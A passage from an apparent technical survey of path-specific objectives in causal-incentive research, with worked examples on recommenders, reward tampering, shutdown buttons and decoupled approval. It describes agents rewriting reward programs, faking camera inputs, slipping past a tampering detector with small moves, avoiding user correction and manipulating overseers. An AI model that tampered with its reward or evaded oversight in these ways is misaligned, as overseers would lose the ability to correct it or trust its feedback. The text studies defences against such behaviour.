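An agent with a path-specific objective can still change a delicate state, but it gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past. An agent whose objective treats the person as staying put takes the long path, because pushing would gain it nothing. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

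Other rules would also prevent the push but would have different effects in other situations. An agent that had to keep the person's position constant would have reason to stop them from going for a swim. If the delicate state were readers' opinions, the same rule would give a news recommender reason to hide a report that might change someone's mind. A ban on affecting opinions at all would exclude most informative articles. Under a path-specific objective, the recommender can show articles that interest readers on their merits, even if readers' opinions change as a result.

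Moral philosophy has long distinguished using something from merely affecting it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action if the agent intends the good effects, does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and the good effects outweigh the bad. A path-specific objective adopts the ban on using bad effects as a means, but it doesn't weigh good against bad. In the earlier example, the recommender prefers the inflaming article, which earns 0.6 clicks on its merits, to the balanced one, which earns 0.5, no matter how angry the inflaming article makes readers. Someone who accepts the doctrine would ask whether the extra tenth of a click is worth the anger. To answer, the designer would have to assign a value to anger, which they were trying to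 avoid.

### Whether removing the incentive removes the intention

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their method creates an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense. By that definition, an agent choosing action *a* intends to affect a set of variables *O* if there is a set *O′* that contains *O* and satisfies

E[U under *a*] ≤ E[U under *a′*, with *O′* fixed at the values it would have under *a*]

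for some alternative action *a′* in a reference set that the modeller chooses. No smaller part of *O′* may satisfy the inequality. In other words, if the agent could have these effects without doing *a*, it would have no further reason to do *a*.

The click-maximising recommender meets this definition with respect to readers' mood. It shows the inflaming article and gets 0.7 clicks. If readers were going to be agitated whichever article they saw, the balanced article would get 0.8 clicks, so the recommender would show that one instead.

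The definition allows for larger sets because an agent can have several sufficient reasons to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one alone. If only one death is fixed, he still has a reason to plant the bomb, so both must be fixed to show that he intended each.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition but reject its extension to particular outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends an outcome if it intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best one it considers possible. Suppose a video recommender earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether this happens. The extension implies that the recommender intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the ordinary viewing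 its choices produce.

Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting gives a value to every background variable. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if some other policy would do at least as well once that outcome, perhaps along with others, was fixed in a group of settings that includes this one. No smaller group of settings or set of variables may be enough. The video recommender then intends a user to watch only in settings where its choice affects whether the user watches.

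Provably, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome variable to its utility. This is the same graphical test as for an instrumental control incentive. If an objective removes every such path through a delicate state, an agent that is optimal for that objective has no instrumental incentive to control the state and does not intentionally influence it.

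When a path remains, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable without intending to affect it. In the earlier case where agitation adds only 0.05 clicks, the recommender has an incentive to control readers' mood but does not intend to affect it, because it would choose the same article even if readers were guaranteed to stay calm.

An agent can also intend to affect a variable without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose the balanced article gets 0.5 clicks whatever the reader's mood. The inflaming article would also get 0.5 if the reader stayed calm, but it agitates the reader and gets only 0.3, so the recommender shows the balanced one. Replacing calm with agitation would not change the balanced article's clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on mood. Yet if calm were guaranteed, the inflaming article would do just as well, so by Halpern and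 Kleiman-Weiner's definition the recommender intends to affect mood. A designer can therefore rule out this intention by finding no causal path from the recommendation through mood to clicks, but not by finding no incentive in a particular model.

Even then, "no intention" has a narrow meaning. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbour's car. By their definition he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if something else were certain to destroy the car. The law also has a concept of indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. If a recommender picks the 0.6-click article on its merits while its model predicts that the article will agitate every reader, it does not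 directly intend to agitate them but would meet the standard for indirect intent.

The guarantee also applies only to the model that the agent is optimising, and a trained agent may have learned a different goal. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing the goal. The tester makes the outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If readers were going to be agitated whichever article they saw, the click-maximiser would switch to the balanced article. A recommender that ignores clicks gained through readers' moods would show the balanced article in either case.

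Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, after instructing it to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple". Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which revealed what the text was about. It is hard to tell a model that an outcome is already guaranteed without also giving it other information.

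### Who makes the choice

The modeller's choice of variables can determine whether an agent counts as using something. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If the model uses a single variable for both, that person intends the death.

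The same thing can happen in a recommender. Suppose an article excites readers, and the excitement causes both extra clicks and anger. Forbidding the route through anger changes nothing, because the clicks come from the excitement. The designer has to forbid the route through excitement, and may then find that much of what readers enjoy also comes through that route.

Engineers can work out which variable carries an effect, but they have no special authority to decide which effects are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. In their simulated recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty, because they think it acceptable to build loyalty by providing good service. Someone who worries about compulsive use might forbid the route through loyalty too. More click data could not settle this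 disagreement, because it is about what a company may do to its users to get clicks.

Sometimes the law already determines which routes to forbid, as with market prices. Otherwise, the company that trains the agent usually decides, and it may lose revenue for every route it forbids. The people who would be harmed may be few and have no part in the decision. In the therapy experiment, 98% of the clients got appropriate advice, so a company that consulted its typical users would have heard nothing about the harm to the other 2%.

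## Writing an objective that leaves out the forbidden routes

Once someone has decided that a recommender shouldn't be rewarded for agitating its readers, an engineer has to turn that decision into a number for the recommender to maximise. The number has to include clicks that come from interest but not those that come from agitation, even though both look the same in a click log. A path-specific objective solves this by scoring each action in a partly imaginary world, where the action has its usual effects along the permitted routes but everything on the forbidden routes happens as it would have under a default action.

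### Direct and indirect effects

The simplest case has an action, an outcome Y and one variable M between them. Let *a* be the action under study and *ā* the default action. Write Y(a, M(ā)) for the outcome if the agent takes *a* but M has the value it would have had under *ā*. This is a nested counterfactual, and Pearl uses it to define two effects:

natural direct effect = E[Y(a, M(ā))] − E[Y(ā)]

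natural indirect effect = E[Y(ā, M(a))] − E[Y(ā)]

The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the action changes but M stays as it was. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when only M changes, to the value it would have had under the new action. In the lecture example from Carey and colleagues, the indirect effect of moving the lecture online, via attendance, is the change in test results if the lecture stayed offline but students attended as though it were online.

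With the balanced article as the default, these effects for the inflaming article are the −0.1 and 0.3 clicks worked out earlier, which add up to its lead of 0.2. They no longer add up to its lead if agitation adds 0.3 to the inflaming article but only 0.1 to the balanced one. The inflaming article still leads by 0.2, but the direct effect is −0.1 and the indirect effect is 0.1, which add up to zero. The missing 0.2 comes from the combination of an inflaming article and an agitated reader, which neither of Pearl's effects includes. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) instead defines the indirect effect as E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(ā))], which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 here. Under this definition the two effects always add up to the total, because the indirect effect includes the combination. The choice of definition makes no difference to an objective that forbids the route through mood,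 because that objective keeps only the direct effect. The direct effect is −0.1 under both definitions, so the inflaming article gets no credit for the combination.

Pearl argues that these quantities answer practical questions. For example, the manufacturer of the drug that causes headaches might want to know whether the drug would still work without that side effect. To model this, the manufacturer wants to disable the arrow from the drug to the headache and keep the headaches that have other causes. Setting every patient's headache to zero would give the wrong answer, because some patients would still have headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them.

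### Cutting arrows

Distinguishing direct from indirect effects is not enough when several routes share a variable. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia and both medicines affect survival. A researcher who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The answer would include the harm AZT does by causing pneumonia but exclude the effect of the extra antibiotics taken to treat it, even though both routes pass through pneumonia.

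Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect covers such cases. It works on arrows:

1. Choose a default action and mark every arrow in the diagram as permitted or forbidden.
2. For each variable, divide its direct causes into those that reach it by a permitted arrow and those that reach it by a forbidden one.
3. In the variable's equation, replace each forbidden cause with the value that cause would have had under the default action, keeping the background terms the same.
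4. Run the altered equations with the new action, and subtract the outcome under the default action.

*Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) describes the scheme as giving the action its "active value" along the chosen paths and its "baseline value" along all the others.

Pearl illustrates the definition with a graph in which X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. As an invented numerical example, let Z = 2X, W = Z + 3X and Y = Z + W, with X = 0 as the default. Raising X to 1 makes Z equal to 2, W equal to 5 and Y equal to 7. To find how much of that 7 comes through the path from X to Z to W to Y, we forbid the arrows from X to W and from Z to Y. This means using the default value of 0 for X in the equation for W and for Z in the equation for Y. Z is still 2, so W is 2 and Y is 2. The path therefore contributes 2 of the 7 units. Of the rest, 2 come through the path from X to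 Z to Y, and 3 through the path from X to W to Y.

This calculation uses Z = 2 to compute W and Z = 0 to compute Y. An intervention on Z would give it the same value in both places, so the definition has to cut arrows instead.

A path-specific objective also helps with a problem from the deception games, where removing all of the signaller's influence on the other player's decision removed its reason to tell the truth as well as its reason to lie. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who can override an AI system but becomes less inclined to do so. The person may have watched the system behave well, which the paper calls trust, or the system may have tampered with what the person sees, which it calls capture. Both routes pass through the person's observations, so the path criterion finds a possible incentive to control them in either case. The paper tests for capture by cutting the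 route from the system's policy through its conduct to the observations. If the system still has an incentive to control what the person sees, the paper classes it as capture. A path-specific objective would instead remove the direct arrow from policy to observations and keep the route through conduct, so that the system could still earn trust by behaving well. This works only if the diagram has a separate arrow for tampering. It has none when a chatbot misleads someone with a selection of true statements, because the chatbot does so through its ordinary conduct.

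A designer who wants to exclude every path through a variable can cut either all the arrows into it or all the arrows out of it. Avin and colleagues prove that both give the same effect. In the recommender, the inflaming article scores 0.4 whether the designer cuts the arrow from article to mood or the arrow from mood to clicks. After cutting the arrow from mood to clicks, clicks in the altered model still depend on mood, but on the mood the reader would have had after the balanced article.

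### The path-specific objective

To turn this effect into an objective an agent can maximise, Farquhar and colleagues need a causal model with a utility, a set of permitted arrows, a default action *ā*, and a policy π for any later decisions. The path-specific objective for an action *a* is the path-specific effect of *a* on utility, relative to *ā*, when later decisions follow π.

The later policy is needed because tomorrow's clicks depend on both today's article and tomorrow's. Today's action has no definite effect on those clicks without an assumption about how tomorrow's article is chosen. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the agent will follow the policy it currently expects to follow. This leaves only one open decision in the diagram, so the path criterion for a single decision applies.

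The designer divides the state of the world at each step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which holds everything else. The agent's actions, Z and S can all affect the reward, as well as both parts of the state at the next step. To protect Z, the objective forbids the arrows to later values of Z from both the agent's actions and S. The arrows from S matter because actions can affect Z indirectly through S. Suppose a recommender shows a reader an article that persuades her to subscribe to an angry columnist's newsletter, which then agitates her every morning. If the designer treats subscriptions as robust and cuts only the arrow from article to mood, the recommender can still gain by agitating her through the newsletter.

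The first of two claims in their Proposition 1 is that the remaining graph allows no instrumental control incentive on Z. This follows from the path criterion, since no directed path now leads from the action to any later value of Z. The agent is optimal for the altered model, so the altered graph describes its incentives, even though all the arrows still exist in the world.

The second claim is a formula. Up to a constant, the objective equals

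U(a, Z(ā)),

the utility of taking *a* with the delicate state replaced by what it would have been under *ā*. The proof applies Pearl's steps. Every cause of Z that the action could have changed now has its default value, so Z has its default value too. The robust state and the rewards respond to *a* as usual, but wherever they depend on Z they use Z(ā). Pearl's last step subtracts the utility under the default action. As Avin and colleagues point out, that term is the same in the altered model as in the original. It is also the same for every action *a*, so subtracting it can't change which action scores highest, and the designer can leave it out.

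With the balanced article as the default, the formula scores the balanced article at 0.5 and the inflaming one at 0.4, as found earlier. Subtracting the constant turns these scores into 0 and −0.1. Under ordinary training the scores were 0.5 and 0.7, so the formula changes the preferred choice from the inflaming article to the balanced one.

The formula also holds for each value of the background term *e*, which stands for how reluctant a reader is to click. The results for the inflaming article fall into four groups:

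| Reader's *e* | Balanced article | Inflaming article, ordinary score | Inflaming article, path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Click | Click | Click |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Click | Click | No click |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | No click | Click | No click |
| Above 0.7 | No click | No click | No click |

Under the ordinary objective, the inflaming article leads because of the readers in the third row, a fifth of the total, who click on it only when it has agitated them. The path-specific objective ignores those clicks. It also ignores clicks on the inflaming article from the readers in the second row, who click on it only when agitated. Since these readers would have clicked on the balanced article, the inflaming article falls behind.

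The click-maximiser had an instrumental control incentive on mood because 0.4 differs from 0.7. The path-specific objective removes the incentive by making 0.4 the score.

### How the substitution works in practice

In an informal account for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues picture the calculation as a twin network. One copy of the causal graph contains the agent's actual decision, and the other contains the default. The copies share their background variables, so both describe the same reader on the same day. Wherever the objective should ignore the actual decision's effect, the calculation uses the value from the default copy.

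Sahbane and colleagues write the method as a three-step algorithm. First, the designer removes the forbidden arrows from the graph. Second, the designer gives each variable that has lost a cause a new rule that doesn't use that cause, based on how the variable naturally behaves. If the variable is another player's decision, the new rule is a policy for that player. Third, the designer trains the agent in the altered model with an ordinary learning algorithm.

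In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) redraws the recommender's diagram along these lines, adding inert posts, which would not change a reader's opinions, and the opinions the reader would have had after seeing them. The reward is the number of clicks the recommender's actual posts would get from a reader with those opinions. An agent trained this way still has an incentive to raise these hypothetical clicks, so it looks for posts that interest people. Carey describes its task as choosing while "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable. Logs don't contain hypothetical clicks, so a designer has to estimate them under further assumptions.

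Medical researchers had already optimised a quantity of this form. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, worked with data on HIV patients in Nigeria. Antiretroviral drugs can fail because they are chemically ineffective or because their toxicity leads patients to stop taking them. Data on outcomes mix the two together. Nabi and colleagues looked for the treatment rule that would give the best results if each patient took the chosen drug as faithfully as they would have taken an easier reference drug. If W is the patient's characteristics, *f*(W) the drug the rule chooses, M adherence and *a′* the reference drug, the rule maximises

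E[Y(f(W), M(a′, W), W)].

This is the same formula as Proposition 1 for a single decision, with adherence in place of the delicate state. A doctor who follows this rule may prescribe a powerful drug that the patient will stop taking. The researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the drug's chemistry, and a rule that also accounted for adherence would harm nobody. A recommender's objective, by contrast, is meant to ignore the route through the delicate state.

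Taylor's earlier proposal, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, differs in one respect. It has no separate default action. The ignored variable takes the distribution that the agent's own behaviour produces, and the agent must then be choosing optimally given that distribution. One of Taylor's examples is an AI with a shutdown button and four options:

| Action | Button ends up | Utility if the button counts as unpressed | Utility if it counts as pressed |
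|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed by someone else | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and with the button counted as pressed, the AI would have done better to shut down at once. If it shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and the AI would have done better to make paperclips. The only solution is to choose between these two actions with equal probability.

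A path-specific objective avoids this circle by fixing a default in advance. If the default is to shut down at once, the button counts as unpressed whatever the AI does, and the scores are those in the third column. The AI makes 10 paperclips. It doesn't destroy the button, since that would mean making one fewer paperclip for no gain. Someone then presses the button, and the AI's actual utility is 0, but this doesn't affect its score under the objective. The AI has behaved as though nobody would shut it down, so it had no reason to prevent a shutdown.

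### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues work out exact returns for the agent that wants the ice cream. The delicate state is the person's position, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point, game ends | 1 point, game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 points, game ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, 0 points | Person stays in the river, 0 points |

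An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. This world is simple enough that the designers could write down what they really want, and Farquhar and colleagues do so with an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 points for barging. On that measure, the ordinary agent scores −1. The path-specific agent is trained without this penalty.

The path-specific objective holds the person's position at its current value each time the agent decides. At the start, the long path scores 1 and the short path scores nothing. Barging first doesn't help, because the objective still treats the person as being on the short path. The agent takes the long path and gets 1 point, with or without the penalty.

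Another version of this agent makes mistakes because it has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, as learning agents often do to explore.

| Agent | What it does | Return | Return after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no errors | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long path, or the short path if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

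The last agent sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. At the next step, the objective holds the person's position fixed there. The short path now scores 10 and the long path 1, so the agent deliberately takes the short path. The objective doesn't penalize the earlier push because it compares only the agent's next possible actions, none of which could have prevented it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that in many cases this is what designers want. An agent that insisted on the long path would not help the person in the river and would also miss the ice cream. If the random errors fall equally on the two unintended actions, such an agent would score about 0.45 after the penalty, half as much as the agent that adapts. The agent that adapts still has no reason to barge on purpose to get the 10 points, because when it decides whether to barge, it scores the rest of the game as if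 the person were still on the path and so doesn't count those points.

That protection depends on using the path-specific score throughout training. If a team trained several agents on the path-specific objective but then kept the one with the highest ordinary return, it would choose the clumsy agent, with a return of 1.43, over the faultless one, with a return of 1. Repeating this process could produce agents that slip more and more often.

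It is also uncomfortable that an agent can push someone into a river and then take advantage of it. If the agent had a fourth action, pulling the person out, the objective would give it no credit for the rescue, for the same reason it gave none for the push. Something similar could happen slowly in a recommender. Each day's objective takes readers as they are that morning, including any changes that earlier articles caused as a side effect, which the recommender is free to exploit. Ward, Everitt and colleagues accept that path-specific objectives don't help with feedback loops such as echo chambers. They suggest combining these objectives with other methods, but warn that adding a penalty for impact on preferences would bring back some of the bad incentives.

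### The performance given up

How much reward a path-specific agent gives up depends on how much of the reward came through the forbidden route and on how good the next best action is. The agent in the barging game gives up nine of the ten points available, and the recommender gives up 0.2 of its 0.7 clicks. In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, where the signaller could score only by influencing the other player, the agent gave up all of its reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, where good predictions earned most of the clicks, path-specific training did not meaningfully reduce accuracy.

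Farquhar and colleagues say the low return in the barging game is "not a mistake", because the reward is assumed to leave out something the designers care about. An agent that scored 10 would have done so at the person's expense. The column with the penalty supports this view, since the faultless path-specific agent gets the highest possible score there without any information about the penalty.

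But they chose the size of the penalty, and the long path is better only when the penalty is more than 9, because barging earns 10 points minus the penalty and the long path earns 1. If the person would only have to step aside onto some grass, a fair penalty might be half a point. The oracle return for barging would then be 9.5, but the path-specific agent would still take the long path for 1. It would do the same if the short path led to a hospital instead of an ice cream. Under this objective, no gain can justify using the person's position, which is right for some delicate states and much too strict for others.

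In the barging game, anyone can check which case applies by writing down the penalty, but this isn't possible for the states the method is meant for. Farquhar and colleagues report no oracle return for their simulated recommender because, as its designers, they don't know what good behaviour toward users' preferences would be.

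## Choosing the baseline and estimating the objective

To score the inflaming article under a path-specific objective, an engineer needs to know how many clicks it would get if readers were in the mood the balanced article would have left them in. Nobody can observe such readers, so the engineer has to supply a value for their mood, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

| Baseline | Value filled in for the delicate state | What the designer needs |
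|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What the state would have become under a policy the designer trusts | A simulator of the whole system |
| State baseline | What an assumed rule of natural drift predicts | Knowledge of how the state changes by itself |
| Fixed state | Its value now | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

The researchers consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as rules of thumb for systems that nobody can simulate well. In their simulated recommender, where the delicate state is users' preferences, the policy baseline used a trusted policy that chose topics at random. The drift rule made each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive to them at every step, and the fixed-state version kept users' initial preferences. Each baseline added less than 15% to the training time.

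The choice of baseline can decide what the agent does. Take the variant of the two-article example in which agitation adds 0.3 clicks to the inflaming article but only 0.1 to the balanced one:

| Mood filled in | Balanced | Inflaming |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agitated | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the trusted policy shows the balanced article, the readers in the calculation are calm and the balanced article wins. If the company's existing click-maximiser is used as the trusted policy, those readers are agitated and the inflaming article wins. The new agent has no incentive to control mood, because the calculation uses the same mood whichever article it picks, but it still shows everyone the inflaming article, as the old system did. With a state baseline, the result depends on the share of readers the designer expects to be agitated anyway, and the inflaming article wins if that share is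 more than half.

Whichever baseline the designer picks, the filled-in value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action it helps to score. If an engineer fills in readers' mood as measured after they have seen the article, the result is ordinary training. Indirect dependence is easier to miss. Suppose a company surveys its readers' mood every Wednesday and uses the result in the objective for the rest of the week. Thursday's choice of article can't affect Wednesday's survey, so the result is safe to use in scoring that choice. But if the objective also credits Monday's article with Thursday's clicks, the agent can gain by choosing a Monday article that agitates readers before the survey.

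Farquhar and colleagues add that the filled-in value should not depend on the policy being trained either, because the standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges on a good policy assume a fixed target. Some of the designs below don't meet this second condition, so they need separate proofs.

### Keeping the current reward function

Several earlier designs are path-specific objectives with a particular baseline, although their inventors described them in other terms. Most address reward tampering, where the delicate state is the mechanism that produces the reward.

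*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the program's settings. An ordinary agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

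Their first remedy, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is current-reward-function optimisation:

1. Read the reward function that is in place now.
2. For each policy the agent might follow, predict the states it would lead to.
3. Score all those states with the current reward function and add up the scores.
4. Take the first action of the best policy, then start again with whatever reward function is in place at the next step.

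With a fixed-state baseline, the agent at step *k* maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times *t*, where Θ_k is the current reward function, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). It gains nothing by rewriting the reward function, because it scores future states with the current one.

The second step can go wrong because the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function is in place at the time. An agent that takes this into account when predicting the future has a reason to keep its current reward function, so that its later actions will serve its current goal. In the grid world, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another version, which plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. This version neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. The difference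 comes from an easily overlooked route from the reward function through the agent's future decisions to the state of the world. Designers might still prefer the version that protects its reward function if they worry more about accidents to the reward program than about losing the ability to change it.

The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the program, for example, the agent might rewrite it to look cooperative and gain from their trust. Farquhar and colleagues' general formula doesn't need this assumption because it replaces the delicate state wherever that state has an effect.

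Freezing the reward program doesn't protect its inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its camera image. Everitt and colleagues discuss computing the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of the image. An agent that needs accurate beliefs to plan will know that the diamonds are fake. But the designers then have to write a reward function that reads those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misreads.

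### Using the reward function that would have existed

Keeping the current reward function has a drawback when the user is still working out what to reward. The agent optimizes only today's version, even if it could predict that the user will change it tomorrow. With a policy baseline, the agent can plan ahead because it uses the reward function that the user would have arrived at if a safe, fixed policy had been acting instead.

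Everitt and colleagues call this design counterfactual reward. To score a candidate policy, the agent first predicts the states, actions and changes to the reward function that the policy would produce. It infers from these what the user intends, and works out from that how the user would have changed the reward function under the safe policy. It then uses those hypothetical reward functions to score the states that the candidate policy leads to. In the grid world, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have corrected the program, so the agent gathers diamonds.

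*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence its goal. It can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

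They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers and cannot alter. Any process for learning rewards can be made so in four steps:

1. Choose a default policy.
2. For each way the world might be, work out what an agent following that policy would have observed.
3. Apply the original learning process to those observations, which assigns reward functions to each possible world.
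4. Let the agent act, learn which world it is in, and weigh the reward functions accordingly.

In the experiment, a child chooses between careers as a banker and a doctor. The child learns which reward function is correct by asking a parent, and the first answer is final. Money is worth 10 points to a banker, and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the father stands closer than the mother. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to ask the mother.

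| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Never asks, and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the middle row, it avoids hearing the answer because that would require it to pursue the smaller reward. The scores in the bottom row partly reflect a choice by Armstrong and colleagues, who define the correct reward as what the mother would say, which is also the counterfactual learner's default. The detour in the top row and the refusal to ask in the middle row are more telling, because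 going straight to the money is better for either career in the top row and the two parents agree in the middle row.

A weaker test, based only on whether the agent can change the reward function on average, would miss some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White's victory is still rewarded half the time, so the average reward function doesn't change. But the agent will swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

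Counterfactual rewards can also make an agent ignore legitimate corrections. Suppose a cleaning robot keeps knocking over vases, so its owner adds a penalty for breakages. Under a default policy of standing still, no vase would have fallen and the owner would not have added the penalty, so the robot may disregard it. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent so that it has no reason to resist changes to the learning process. If the counterfactual rule caused trouble, the owner could then replace it with the current reward function. They also warn that the agent still has a reason to find out what the user would have wanted, possibly by interrogating the user by force.

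### Scoring a different action from the one taken

Counterfactual reward requires the agent to work out how its reward function would have changed under another policy. Decoupled approval needs no such prediction and works with ordinary trial-and-error learning. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, let a supervisor rate actions according to their long-term merits. At each step, the agent:

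1. Draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. Carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, which they call the query.
3. Receives a rating of the query, which the action it carried out may have corrupted.
4. Makes the query more or less likely in future, in proportion to the rating.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 5, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any rating recorded at that step. An ordinary agent gets 5 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose a decoupled agent starts out equally likely to do either. Depending on whether it presses the button, its queries about working receive 5 or 15, an average of 10, and its queries about pressing receive 0 or 10, an average of 5. The button raises both average ratings by 5, so working is still rated 5 higher than pressing, as it should be.

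The proof generalises this arithmetic. Write δ for the true rating of the query *k*, *c* for the corruption, and ∇log π(*k*) for the change in the policy's parameters that makes *k* more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the query independently of the action that causes the corruption. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so these changes average to zero. The second factor is therefore zero, and only the true ratings affect the expected update.

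Farquhar and colleagues interpret the method as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own. A separate draw from that policy determines what happens to the reward mechanism. The value filled in therefore depends on the policy but not on the action the agent is scoring.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, so an agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing a block.

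| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
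| Ordinary, with protected access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with protected access had nothing to gain by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so that is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, a standard family of learning algorithms, reached the same rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from replacing long-run rewards with approval of single actions, which removed the reason to prepare for later tampering. The agent trained with the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and the detector often failed to register the movement.

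The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and few human supervisors could judge long-term consequences as well. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If pressing the button raised only the rating for pressing it, queries about that action would sometimes receive the inflated rating, and the agent could learn to press the button.

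### Freezing a model of the user

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. The designer trains the model, freezes it, and then trains the recommender on its predictions. Changing the user's opinions doesn't increase the recommender's reward, because the frozen model doesn't change with them. This is a fixed-state baseline with the user's preferences as the delicate state.

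The model has to predict what the original user would click. If it is trained on clicks from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, its predictions will include the effect of that change. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on clicks for posts that people saw individually.

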